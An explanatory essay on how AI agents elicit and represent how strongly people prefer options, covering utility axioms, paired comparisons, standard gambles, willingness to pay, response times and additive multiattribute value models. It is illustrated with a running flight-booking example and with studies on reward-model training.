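# How AI agents elicit and represent graded human preferences

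## Acting on someone else's preferences: the basic ideas

Preference elicitation is the process of finding out what a person wants, and how strongly, so that someone else, increasingly an AI system, can choose on that person's behalf. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give a simple example of how this can go wrong. A traveller asks an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent does, but the itinerary has an extremely long layover. The traveller would have wanted to avoid that but never told the agent so, and the ticket may well be nonrefundable.

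The agent followed its instruction exactly, but the instruction didn't mention time or how much extra the traveller would pay to save it. Adding "and no long layovers" would help only a little, because the agent still wouldn't know how long is too long, or whether she would accept a nine-hour layover to save $600. She probably meant something like "cheap, unless a bit more money buys a much better trip", and the agent needs numbers for "a bit" and "much".

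Economists call the person in this position the *principal*. The *agent* here is an AI system that acts or makes decisions for her. In the textbook version of the principal–agent problem, the agent has interests of its own, like a house seller's broker who would rather close quickly than hold out for a better price. Ellis and Huang point to a newer version, in which the principal cannot fully put her preferences into words and the agent need not have interests of its own. *Elicitation* is any way of finding out what she prefers by asking or observing, such as using a questionnaire, asking a follow-up question or looking through last year's bookings. The *preference record* is whatever the agent stores as a result, which might be numbers, an ordering, a probability distribution or a paragraph of text. In the traveller's case, the agent elicited her preferences only by accepting the phrase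 "the cheapest flight", which became the entire record.

From the 1960s on, decision analysts used long interviews with executives and public officials to quantify what they valued. Recommender systems, which spread in the 1990s, mostly inferred tastes from ratings, purchases and clicks instead of interviewing people. In *Your agent, whose interests?*, Azhar (2026) quotes the computer scientist Pattie Maes, who in 1994 described software assistants that learn from their user and from agents assisting other users. An agent built on a language model can interview its user, study their purchase history and then buy things for them.

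Consumers can already hand their spending to an agent. In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, which makes bookings and purchases for its user and negotiates on the user's behalf, as Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*, reported, and Azhar notes that it soon became the top free iPhone app in the United States. Azhar also sees a possible conflict of interests, and Meta has promised to keep users' conversations away from advertising. Whether an agent is loyal to its user is a separate question from whether it knows what she wants, and a perfectly loyal agent can still buy the wrong ticket. (Some agents cannot buy the ticket at all: according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, United announced its ban in November 2026, citing security risks and possible violations of federal rules.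 The traveller will have to fly with someone else.)

### Three flights, and then a fourth

An *attribute* is one respect in which options differ and about which the principal may care. Real flights have dozens. Two are enough to start with, price and total travel time, and three flights:

| Flight | Price | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| A | $900 | 30 hours |
| B | $1,300 | 23 hours |
| C | $1,900 | 20 hours |

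Suppose the traveller ranks B first, A second and C last. Each comparison in that ranking is an *ordinal preference*. It shows which of two options she prefers, but not by how much.

For a ranking like this to exist, her preferences have to meet two conditions, which economists call axioms. Completeness means that for any two options, she prefers one or finds them equally good. If she can't compare two options, her preferences are incomplete, because she leaves the pair unranked rather than tied. Transitivity means that if she likes B at least as much as A, and A at least as much as C, then she likes B at least as much as C. The usual argument for transitivity is that a person who violates it can be exploited. Suppose she holds a ticket for A and prefers B to A, A to C and C to B. A trader can swap her ticket for B, then C, then A again, charging a cent each time, which leaves her with her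 original ticket and three cents less.

When both conditions hold over a list of flights, one can assign each flight a number so that she always prefers the flight with the higher number. A rule that assigns numbers this way is a *utility function*. The numbers represent only the order of her preferences. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 for B, A and C give the same ranking as 100, 2 and 1, so one can't conclude from the 100 that she cares a great deal about getting B.

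Now the airline adds flight D, which costs $600 and takes 33 hours. It is the cheapest of the four and also the slowest. Should the agent switch to it? From the ranking of A, B and C the agent cannot work this out, because two people who agree on that ranking can disagree about D. Take one traveller who would pay $60 to save an hour and another who would pay $80. Multiplying the hours by that figure and adding the price gives each flight a total cost, the lower the better:

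| Flight | Total cost at $60 an hour | Total cost at $80 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| A | $2,700 | $3,300 |
| B | $2,680 | $3,140 |
| C | $3,100 | $3,500 |
| D | $2,580 | $3,240 |

Both travellers rank the original three flights B, A, C. Flight D costs $700 less than B but takes ten hours longer, so it is the better choice for a traveller who values an hour of her time at less than $70. The traveller who values an hour at $60 should therefore take D, while the one who values it at $80 should stay with B.

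The ranking gives some information about how much she values an hour. Moving from A to B costs $400 and saves seven hours, or about $57 an hour, and she thinks that is worthwhile. Moving from A to C costs $1,000 and saves ten hours, or $100 an hour, and she thinks that is too expensive. So if every hour is worth the same to her, she values an hour at between $57 and $100. The choice about D depends on whether that value is above or below $70, which the agent can't tell from the ranking.

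With a dollar value per hour, the agent can rank D, and any other flight that differs only in price and duration, without asking her again. It can also tell how much better one flight is than another. At $80 an hour, B beats D by $100 and C by $360. This is a *cardinal*, or graded, preference, which means somebody has measured its strength, so the size of a difference is meaningful. If the agent mistakenly picks D over B, she loses the equivalent of $100, which may not justify waking her at 3 a.m. to check. These comparisons assume that every hour counts the same, which may be false, since the thirtieth hour of a journey is probably worse than the tenth.

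### Preferences over gambles

The dollar figure applies to flights that go to plan. Airlines cancel flights and passengers miss connections, so much of what an agent buys is a gamble. A standby ticket, for example, might put the traveller on B with probability p and otherwise on C, at the fare of whichever flight she takes. At what p should the agent prefer standby to a confirmed seat on A?

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard treatment in 1947. They kept completeness and transitivity, applied them to gambles as well as sure things, and added two more conditions, continuity and independence. Continuity means that, since A lies between B and C in her ranking, there must be some p at which she is indifferent between the standby ticket and A. This rules out outcomes so terrible that no chance of them, however small, is acceptable. Independence means that if she prefers B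 to A, she must also prefer a coin flip between B and C to a coin flip between A and C, because the chance of C that both gambles share should make no difference.

Their theorem is that a person's preferences meet all four conditions exactly when there is a utility function such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Her preferences determine this function except for its zero point and the size of its unit. If u works, then so does a·u + b for any positive number a and any number b, and no other function does.

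Suppose she is indifferent at p = 0.7. If we set the utility of C at 0 and of B at 1, the standby ticket has an expected utility of 0.7, so A must also have a utility of 0.7. Someone else could set C at 20 and B at 120, which would put A at 90. On both scales, the gap between C and A is 7/3 times the gap between A and B. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. "Twice as good" has no meaning on such a scale, and one person's units do not convert into another's.

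The gamble scale and the dollar scale can disagree. Suppose the traveller is the one who values an hour at $80. Measured by her total costs, A is about 56% of the way from C up to B, so if she wanted only the lowest average cost, she would take standby whenever p was above 0.56, but she requires 0.7. The difference reflects her caution about risk, which can't be inferred from the value she puts on an hour. An agent that has only the $80 figure will take risks with her trip that she would refuse. Other methods can also produce a graded scale, such as the Bradley–Terry model, which uses how reliably a person picks one option over another.

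People often violate independence. Ellis and Huang had 267 American adults choose between pairs of lotteries, several of which tested the axiom. In one comparison, a subject chooses between a sure prize and an 80% chance of a larger one. In another, both probabilities are divided by four, leaving a 25% chance of the smaller prize or a 20% chance of the larger. Independence requires the same choice both times, but people in experiments of this type commonly take the sure prize in the first comparison and gamble on the larger prize in the second. Each subject had four opportunities to show a reversal of this general kind, in either direction. A quarter showed none, 52% showed one or two, and 23% showed three or four. Some of these reversals will be mistakes made by tired subjects. But a person who reverses systematically has no utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, so an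 agent that stores one for her is only approximating her preferences. The approximation can still be good enough to use. A standard expected-utility model, fitted to 13 of each subject's choices, correctly predicted 75% of the choices that the subject made later.

### Four ways to fail

When an agent buys the wrong ticket, the mistake can have entered at any of four places, and the remedies differ.

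The traveller may have had no settled preference for the agent to find. Many people have never put a price on an hour in transit. If asked, they will give a number, but it may be a constructed preference, formed while answering, and could be different next week. The payments company Visa (2026) says shopping is hard for AI because consumers often do not clearly know what they want when they start, which is a mild version of the same problem. For example, they know that they want a television but have not thought about the specifications.

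Alternatively, she may have had a preference that the question distorted. "What would you pay to escape a gruelling 30-hour journey?" may well suggest that she puts a higher value on her time than "How many extra hours would you accept to save $400?", though both are meant to measure the same trade-off. Failing to ask can do as much damage, as with the cheapest-flight traveller, who would have objected to the layover if anyone had mentioned it.

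The record may also be unable to hold her answer, even when she knows what she wants and the agent asks well. A single dollar value per hour cannot express "I don't mind 30 hours unless I'm working the next morning". Spending limits are cruder still. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) describes OpenAI's Wallet, which lets agents pay within limits that the customer sets. A $1,500 limit would stop an agent from booking flight C but give it no reason to choose B over A.

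Finally, an agent can have a good record of someone's preferences and still act badly on it. It might have the right figure, $80 an hour, but overlook flight B on the second page of results, forget the baggage fee, or buy a nonrefundable fare for a meeting that is likely to be rescheduled.

In practice, these are hard to tell apart from the outside. Visa tested 22 AI models on 15 shopping tasks, with three attempts at each. To pass, a model had to uncover all of the customer's assigned requirements, then buy a suitable item or, if there was none, buy nothing. The models passed 57.2% of their runs. The five models that uncovered the most requirements passed 70.2%, and the five that uncovered the fewest passed 44.4%. Part of that gap is built in, because uncovering the requirements was half of the test. Of the failed runs, 54% still ended in a purchase, either because the model bought something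 that did not meet a requirement it knew about or because it bought before it had found out all of the requirements. Better questions would help only with the second problem. The task also fixes the customer's requirements in advance, so the benchmark cannot detect unsettled preferences, and real shoppers are likely to be harder to buy for.

Replacing one part of a process and keeping the rest can show where it fails, and Ellis and Huang did something close to this. Their subjects made 13 choices between lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI agent, and then made 13 more choices, which the language model Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict. It was right 71% of the time using the subjects' instructions and 74% using their earlier choices. When Claude wrote the instructions itself from those earlier choices, a second copy using only that text was right 73% of the time. Written instructions could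 therefore convey a subject's preferences about as well as the choices did, and the model could act on them. Most of the loss occurred when people tried to describe their own preferences. The loss was small, but so was the room for improvement, since a model given no information about the subject was already right 65% of the time. The subjects also saw every prize and probability on the screen, whereas a traveller describing what she wants from a flight has to think of the attributes herself.

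## Measuring how strongly a person prefers something

Whether the agent should book flight D came down to one number, the price the traveller puts on an hour of her time. There are several ways to get a number like that out of her, and the answers come in different units. Suppose the agent wants to know how much better flight B is for her than flight A:

| Instrument | What the agent asks or records | Example answer |
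|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | "Rate each flight from 0 to 100." | B gets 80, A gets 65 |
| Paired comparisons | "B or A?", on many occasions | She picks B 73% of the time |
| Standard gamble | "What chance of B, with C otherwise, is as good as a sure seat on A?" | 70% |
| Willingness to pay | "You hold a ticket for A. What is the most you would pay to swap it for B?" | $560 |
| Response time | How long she takes to choose | 4 seconds |

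The $560 is seven hours at $80 each. Since B costs only $400 more than A, B leaves her $160 better off. To convert any of the other answers into dollars, or into each other, the agent has to assume something about how she produces them.

### Rating scales

In *Transhiatal vs extended transthoracic resection in oesophageal carcinoma*, each patient marked a cross on a 100-millimetre line running from "worst imaginable health" to "perfect health". Patients find this easy, but researchers often don't accept the scores as true utilities, because the patient takes no risk in giving them. The traveller likewise gives up nothing by rating B at 80 and A at 65. The 15-point gap measures how strongly she prefers B only if a point is worth the same all along the line, and it isn't if she saves everything above 80 for business class.

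An agent can also ask a person directly how much she prefers one option to another. Much of the recent work on this comes from people who train language models. They show a person two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a *reward model*, a program that scores responses so that the preferred ones tend to score higher. Then they train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. Some also ask the person to rate the preferred response as negligibly better, slightly better, better or significantly better.

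Labels for how strongly a person prefers one response to another don't come with numbers, so developers have chosen their own. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes several conversions. Meta's Llama 2 team tried adding a margin to the score gap they trained for, using 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four labels from strongest to weakest. The team behind the HelpSteer2 dataset counted the strongest preferences three times as heavily as the weakest. Another team treated the four labels as 95%, 85%, 75% and 65% probabilities that the preferred response was really better.

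Afsharrad and colleagues learn from the data how large a score difference each label represents. They place boundaries along the scale of score differences, so that everything between two neighbouring boundaries counts as, say, "slightly better", and adjust the boundaries and scores together to fit the labels people gave. On comparisons kept out of training, the predicted label was within one level of the true one about 85% of the time. Being within one level is a lenient test on such a short scale. The boundaries also describe only how annotators use the labels, which may differ from how much they value a better response.

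### Paired comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

Choosing between two flights is easier than rating them, but one choice gives only an order. The usual way to get strength out of choices is to look at how consistent they are. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard model in 1952. If options i and j have utilities u_i and u_j, the probability that a person picks i is

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_i − u_j)).

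Turned around, this gives the gap from the choice rate:

u_i − u_j = ln(P / (1 − P)).

If the traveller picks B over A 73% of the time, the gap between them is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. If she picks B 99% of the time, the gap is ln(99), or about 4.6. At 50% it is zero. Gaps add up, so if B beats A by 1 and A beats C by 1, B should beat C by 2. An agent can check this by testing whether she picks B over C about 88% of the time.

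When an agent infers the strength of a preference from a person's choices, it measures that strength in units of the noise in those choices. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) divides the gap between two options' values by a noise parameter, σ. If two people have the same preferences but one chooses carelessly, her choice rates will be closer to 50%, and an agent that ignores σ will conclude that she cares less.

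A bigger problem arises when nearly everyone picks the same option. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two improvements to a chatbot's answer. One corrects an obvious spelling mistake, and the other replaces dangerously wrong medical advice with accurate advice. Nearly everyone picks the improved answer both times, so Bradley–Terry gives the two improvements the same size. Similarly, the traveller would reliably pick a $1,299 ticket over an identical one at $1,300, and B over a 60-hour itinerary at the same price. A choice rate measures how reliably people can tell which option is better, which doesn't necessarily reflect how much better it is. Real datasets make this worse because they usually contain each pair only once, so there is no rate to measure and the model has to infer the gap from similar pairs.

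An even split is ambiguous too. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models a chooser with limited attention, for whom

ln(P / (1 − P)) = η + β × (true gap).

Here β is how much of the difference she takes in, and η is any default leaning, such as a habit of picking the first option listed. A 50–50 split can mean that two options are equally good, or that they differ a great deal and she didn't notice, for example because the difference was on page four of the fare rules. Choices alone can't distinguish these cases. When β is low, halving it roughly quadruples the number of answers needed to find out which option is better.

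Uneven attention can reverse a ranking, as Xing shows with an example that also applies to the three flights. Suppose the traveller likes B best, then A, then C. She picks B over A 60% of the time and A over C 88% of the time, but B over C only 60% of the time, because the website hides C's price when it shows B and C together. The majority choice in each pair matches her true preference. But if the agent asks about each pair 100 times, A wins 40 + 88 = 128 comparisons and B wins 60 + 60 = 120. Bradley–Terry ranks options by total wins when every pair comes up equally often, so it puts A first.

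Xing looked for this kind of inconsistency in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models. In 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models, cycles that one score per model can't reproduce made up 4.2% of the variation in log odds, compared with 2.5% expected from chance. The excess is statistically significant but small, and Xing acknowledges that it may come from pooling different voters and prompts rather than from inattention.

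### The standard gamble

The traveller's standby ticket was a standard gamble, and her answer put flight A at 0.7 on a scale from C (0) to B (1). The answer doesn't depend on how noisy her choices are, so the method works even when she would never hesitate between two of the flights.

People find it hard to name such a probability outright, so interviewers approach it through a series of choices. In *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place*, a study of breast reconstruction, the interviewer might offer a patient either a good result for certain or a gamble with a 95% chance of an excellent result and a 5% chance of a poor one. If she takes the gamble, the next one has chances of 90% and 10%, and the odds keep worsening until she chooses the certain result. The oesophageal cancer study alternated between high and low probabilities instead.

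Reading the answer as a utility assumes that people weigh probabilities at face value, and they often don't. Health economists can see the effect by comparing the gamble with a second method, the time trade-off, which replaces risk with years of life. In an example from *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years*, someone who finds ten years with frequent headaches as good as seven years without them gives life with headaches a utility of 0.7. *QALYs without bias?* (Lipman, Brouwer and Attema, 2019) measured three health states both ways and found significantly different utilities. After it corrected for people's distortion of probabilities, the extra weight they put on losses, and the changing value of additional years of life, the differences were no longer significant. The traveller's answer to an uncorrected gamble therefore reflects her attitude to risk as well as how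 much she values flight A.

*Experience and rationality under risk* uses a method, proposed by Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe, that cancels out the distortion of probabilities without measuring it. Suppose an agent offers the traveller a coin flip that pays $200 on heads and $50 on tails. It then describes a second flip that pays only $10 on tails, and asks how much heads would have to pay to make the second flip just as good. She says $260. The agent raises the first flip's payout on heads from $200 to $260 and asks again, and she says $340. Both times, the extra money on heads made up for the same $40 loss on tails, so going from $200 to $260 is worth as much to her as going from $260 to $340. This holds even if she gives heads too much or too little weight, because she gives it the same weight both times. The method requires a long series of odd questions, and an error in one answer carries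 over into the next.

### Willingness to pay

Money is a convenient unit for an agent that buys things, and the traveller already knows how to use it. But if she expects to pay whatever amount she names, she will name less than the most she would be willing to pay.

*PRISM-X (2026)*, a set of experiments on personalised AI models, used a procedure that gives people no reason to misstate what they would pay. Participants named their maximum price for a weekly subscription to each of four AI assistants. The researchers then picked one assistant at random and compared the bid for it with their own cost of providing it. The bid could not affect that cost. Participants who bid at least the cost got the subscription at cost price, and the others got nothing.

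Suppose the traveller faces the same procedure for the swap from A to B, which is worth $560 to her. Her best bid is that true value, because a lower or higher bid can leave her worse off. If she bids $300 and the price turns out to be $400, she misses a swap that would have left her $160 better off. If she bids $700 and the price is $650, she has to pay $90 more than the swap is worth to her.

### The case for collecting amounts

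Whitfill and Slocum think that language-model developers should ask people how much better one response is than another, not only which is better. They first prove that no training method given only which response is better on each prompt is guaranteed to choose the best available model for every possible set of preferences.

The proof uses two prompts and two models, with model 1 better on the first prompt and model 2 better on the second. One developer cares more about the first prompt and so prefers model 1, while another cares more about the second and prefers model 2. Both give the same answers when asked which response is better on each prompt. Any training method therefore gets identical data from both developers, however many of these answers it collects, and picks the same model for both, which is wrong for one of them.

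The traveller's agent has the same difficulty if her budget covers either flight B with a distant hotel or flight A with a hotel next to her meeting. Even if the agent is certain that she prefers B to A and the near hotel to the far one, those two preferences don't determine which package to buy.

The theorem is narrower than the title *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* suggests, since it covers only comparisons of responses to a single prompt. The agent could ask the traveller which package she prefers, which is also an ordinal question, and the standard gamble builds its whole graded scale from ordinal choices. The data in the theorem don't include any question that weighs one improvement against another. That question is expensive to ask about whole language models, and Whitfill and Slocum suggest that a labeler might need weeks to decide between two of them.

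Their alternative is to ask, for each pair of responses, the most the labeler would pay to get the better one instead of the worse. If w is that amount for moving from response y to response y′ on prompt x, they fit a reward r by minimising the sum, over all judgments, of

(r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)².

If a labeler would pay $5 for one improvement and 10 cents for another, the reward gap for the first should be fifty times as large as for the second. Whitfill and Slocum prove that the model with the highest average reward is the most preferred one, given enough data and assuming a dollar is always worth the same.

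Five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, gave more than 25,000 such judgments. They reported that adding an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than just picking a winner. One of the higher amounts, 6.34, was for preferring a proper answer to a data structures question over a response containing only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". One of the lower amounts, 0.13, was for preferring a more formal explanation of the nuclear family.

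A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% lower mean squared error than a model trained only on the winners. The comparison favored the first model, because only that model was trained on amounts. But the result does show that the amounts were more than noise, and that fitting Bradley–Terry to the wins had not already recovered them.

Whitfill and Slocum then ran three experiments comparing direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a language model on which of two responses a person prefers, with a version that trains on how strongly the person prefers it.

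In the first experiment, the two candidate models differed on only three prompts, so labelers could say which model they preferred overall. Over 401 trials, training on amounts favoured the preferred model 90% of the time and DPO 83%. In the 48 trials where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%, which add up to more than 100% because a tie counts as a success for both. Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded this one after it looked promising, so the seven-point lead is probably too high.

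The second experiment used an existing reward model in place of people. Training on amounts produced responses with a 50% higher average reward, and did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. However, these amounts contained no human error, which would be the main concern.

The third used the labelers' real judgments:

| Measure | DPO | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
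| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as rated by Claude | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on amounts barely changed how often the model was right. The model did better on the pairs that mattered more and worse on style, as the theory predicts. But most of these figures are close to chance, and Whitfill and Slocum report no significance tests for them. The figures are also sensitive to the training set-up. Changing one setting could raise the top-right figure from 51.6% to 65% or lower it to 34%.

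The payments in these experiments were hypothetical, but Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research that found little difference between real and hypothetical payments. If people inflate every hypothetical amount by the same factor, the ratios between amounts are still accurate, but the ratios are wrong too if people inflate amounts more for causes that sound worthy, such as medical accuracy.

The proof also assumes that a dollar has constant value, but the traveller's answers to the coin flips show that for her it doesn't. Going from $200 to $260 was worth as much to her as going from $260 to $340, so the later dollars counted for less. This hardly matters for small purchases, but it might for a $1,000 difference in fares.

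How much a person would pay also depends on how much money they have. A consultant who would pay $200 to avoid a layover and a student who would pay $20 may dislike it equally. Whitfill and Slocum put labelers on a common scale by dividing each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation. But this also erases real differences in how much people care, since someone who minds everything ends up on the same scale as someone who minds very little. An agent with a single principal can mostly ignore these problems, because it compares that person's amounts only with each other. They matter if the agent books for a whole family, or if its developers trained it on other people's amounts.

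### When comparisons beat numbers

Developers have mostly avoided asking for numbers because they expect people to be bad at giving them. Shah and colleagues tested this on seven tasks, with 100 online workers per task. They randomly assigned each worker either to compare items or to give each item a number, then turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which was larger. If numbers contained all the information in comparisons and more, the converted answers should have been at least as accurate as the direct comparisons.

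| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, giving numbers | Median time, comparing | Median time, giving numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
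| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was more accurate on six of the seven tasks and faster on all of them. (The last two tasks have no correct answers, so "errors" there means disagreement between workers.)

A number contains more information than a choice, so which is better depends on how much noisier the numbers are. Shah and colleagues compared the two for judgments with normally distributed errors. The squared error in the estimated utilities shrinks at the same rate with either kind of answer, so collecting more answers doesn't change which is better. Let σ² be the noise variance in comparisons and σ_c² the noise variance in numbers. Comparisons are better if σ_c² is greater than b_u·σ², and numbers are better if σ_c² is less than b_ℓ·σ². The factors b_u and b_ℓ depend on how noisy the comparisons are and how far apart the utilities can be. Between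 the two thresholds, the theory doesn't determine which is better.

Their data fit this reasonably well. With answers from five workers at a time, comparisons gave about half the squared error of numerical answers on distances (0.168 for comparisons, 0.330 for numbers) and somewhat less error on piano notes. On spelling, where the two kinds of answer were almost equally noisy, numbers did as well as comparisons or slightly better (0.350 for numbers, 0.358 for comparisons).

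These results count against Whitfill and Slocum less than they appear to. Shah's workers gave a number to one item at a time, while Whitfill and Slocum's labelers saw both responses and priced only the difference between them. That probably helps explain why adding the amounts took them so little extra time. Comparing also isn't always faster than rating. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments (2026)*, eight participants were not significantly faster at comparing captions than at rating them, though they found comparing more natural.

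Shah's rule also holds only if people's inconsistency reflects the size of the gap. For the spelling mistake and the medical error it doesn't, and more comparisons won't fix that. So comparisons are better when the agent mainly needs an order, or when the options are close enough that the traveller sometimes picks either. Amounts are better when her choices are nearly certain, or when the agent has to trade an improvement in one place against one in another and can't ask about the two together. The agent can also have her pick the better option first and then put an amount on the difference, as Whitfill and Slocum did.

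### Response time

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, and an agent can time the traveller without asking her anything extra. Psychologists describe the link with the drift-diffusion model. Evidence builds up in her mind at an average rate r, equal to the utility gap, with random noise on top, and she chooses when the total reaches a threshold a in either direction. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use these formulas:

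P = 1 / (1 + e^(−2ar)), average time = a·tanh(ar) / r.

The first is Bradley–Terry again, with the gap multiplied by 2a. Setting a to 1 gives:

| Utility gap r | Chance of picking the better option | Average time (model units) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 2.3 | 99% | 0.43 |
| 4.6 | 99.99% | 0.22 |

Telling the last two rows apart by choices alone would take hundreds of answers, because the worse option is almost never chosen, but the average response time halves from one row to the next. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for linear rewards, the error of a choice-only estimate grows exponentially with the size of the utilities, and that using response times removes this exponential growth. They simulated the response times in their experiments with the same model, so the results can't show whether people behave that way.

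Two papers from 2026 extend the theory. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* proves that a model cannot always adapt to a new kind of person from choices alone, but that response times make this adaptation possible under drift-diffusion assumptions. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues show that choices and response times together can recover the average preference of a group of anonymous people, even if each person answers only once.

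Echenique and colleagues also tested their method on real data, 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match with the group's average preference, their estimate reached about 0.998, while an estimate from choices alone levelled off at about 0.994. The improvement is small, and the task was a simple one in which everyone weighs money against delay. The method also requires everyone to have the same threshold, though some people are more cautious than others.

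Response time has worked less well on longer material. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) ranked each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest, so that slow readers would not look indifferent, and trained a reward model to give faster choices larger reward gaps. With simulated times, the method matched Bradley–Terry using 61–83% of the data. With real times from MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons by 227 crowdworkers, response time was not a useful signal. The annotators had also been answering other questions about each pair, which may have obscured the signal.

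Kaufmann and colleagues tested two other signs of preference strength on the same data. Asking annotators whether their preference was slight or clear improved the score on a separate benchmark by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Using the agreement among four annotators improved it by 3.0 points, but an agent with only one principal can't measure agreement between people.

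Response time can be a misleading measure of preference strength even when it is recorded accurately. A reader can spot a misspelled word in a second but may need a minute to notice that a medical dose is wrong. If faster responses are taken to mean stronger preferences, the spelling mistake will be ranked as more important than the wrong dose.

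## Breaking a preference into attributes and trade-offs

A dollar value per hour is enough to rank flights that differ only in price and duration. For options with any number of attributes, the standard tool is the additive model, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. Each option gets a score on each attribute, usually 0 for the worst level on offer and 1 for the best, and its value is the weighted sum of those scores:

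v(x) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ).

The weights add up to 1. For the original three flights, price scores 1 at $900 and 0 at $1,900, and time scores 1 at 20 hours and 0 at 30. If price has weight w, time has weight 1 − w:

| Flight | Price score | Time score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | w |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 − 0.1w |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 − w |

C is best when w is below 1/3, B is best when w is between 1/3 and about 0.64, and A is best above that. So the agent can choose correctly with only a rough estimate of w.

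The weights also imply a dollar value for time. The $1,000 price range is worth w and the ten-hour time range is worth 1 − w, so an hour is worth 100(1 − w)/w dollars. The two thresholds correspond to $200 and $57 an hour, which is what the traveller pays for each hour saved by moving from B to C and from A to B, respectively. A traveller who values an hour at $80 has a w of 5/9, or about 0.56.

### When scores can be added

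Adding scores works only if the traveller's trade-offs between some attributes don't depend on the levels of the others. Decision analysts call this condition *mutual preferential independence*. For any group of attributes, her ranking of options that differ only in that group must stay the same whatever the levels of the remaining attributes. Smith and Dyer (2021) explain in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* that, with three or more attributes, an additive value function exists if and only if this condition holds.

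The assumption that an attribute's weight doesn't depend on the other attributes fails easily. Suppose the agent is booking a package with a hotel and perhaps a rental car. The traveller would pay an extra $60 a night to stay near her meeting if she had no car, but only $15 if she had one, because the drive is short. No single weight on location fits both cases. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, gives a similar example of a house buyer who cares less about a nearby swimming pool if there is already a park. Morton replaces both attributes with what they provide, somewhere to exercise. The agent could likewise replace location and car with "minutes to the meeting". Where no such substitute exists, the agent needs a model that allows interactions between attributes or conditional preferences.

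With only two attributes, preferential independence is too weak. For the flights, it means only that cheaper is better at any duration and shorter is better at any price. Smith and Dyer note that a further condition, *corresponding tradeoffs*, is necessary. Suppose that at a $900 fare the traveller would pay $160 to cut a 30-hour trip to 28 hours, and also $160 to cut a 24-hour trip to 21. If at a $1,300 fare she would pay only $120 for the first cut, the condition requires that she also be willing to pay exactly $120 for the second. The condition could fail if expensive fares include a lounge, which makes layovers more bearable but not hours in the air.

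Pöyhönen writes in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (1998) that attributes often aren't preferentially independent, but most analysts don't check for independence and use the additive model because it is simple.

Scoring travel time on a straight line from 20 to 30 hours again assumes that every hour matters equally. To avoid that, the agent could ask the traveller which travel time is halfway in value between 20 and 30 hours. If the traveller says 27 hours, then 27 scores 0.5, and B's 23 hours score about 0.79 instead of 0.7. B is then the best flight for any w between about 0.26 and 0.66.

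Smith and Dyer warn that this halfway question also requires *difference independence*, meaning that an improvement in one attribute feels equally large whatever the levels of the others. In their example, a person values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length and a term for consumption. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so an additive model exists. But if an analyst asks for the quality halfway between 0.2 and 1, the person would naturally answer 0.6, while the additive model requires 0.45. An analyst who uses 0.6 may rank the options wrongly.

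The agent can ask about money instead. If the traveller would pay as much to get from 30 hours to 27 as from 27 to 20, then 27 is the midpoint in value. Smith and Dyer point out that this assumes the amounts don't depend on how much she is already paying.

### Asking for weights

In the additive model, an attribute's weight measures the value of changing that attribute from its worst level to its best. People can answer "How important is price to you?", but their answers don't give a usable weight. Morton calls such questions meaningless because they don't mention any amounts. Pöyhönen imagines a job seeker who says that salary matters most, yet wouldn't take an otherwise worse job for an extra ten Finnish marks.

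In *swing weighting*, people judge that change directly. Morton has a house buyer imagine owning a house that is the worst on every attribute, until a fairy godmother offers to improve one attribute at a time. The buyer ranks the improvements, then says how much each is worth compared with the first. Cutting the cost from £220,000 to £120,000 comes first and counts as 1. Moving to the centre is worth 0.85, an extra 200 square feet 0.5, and period character 0.3.

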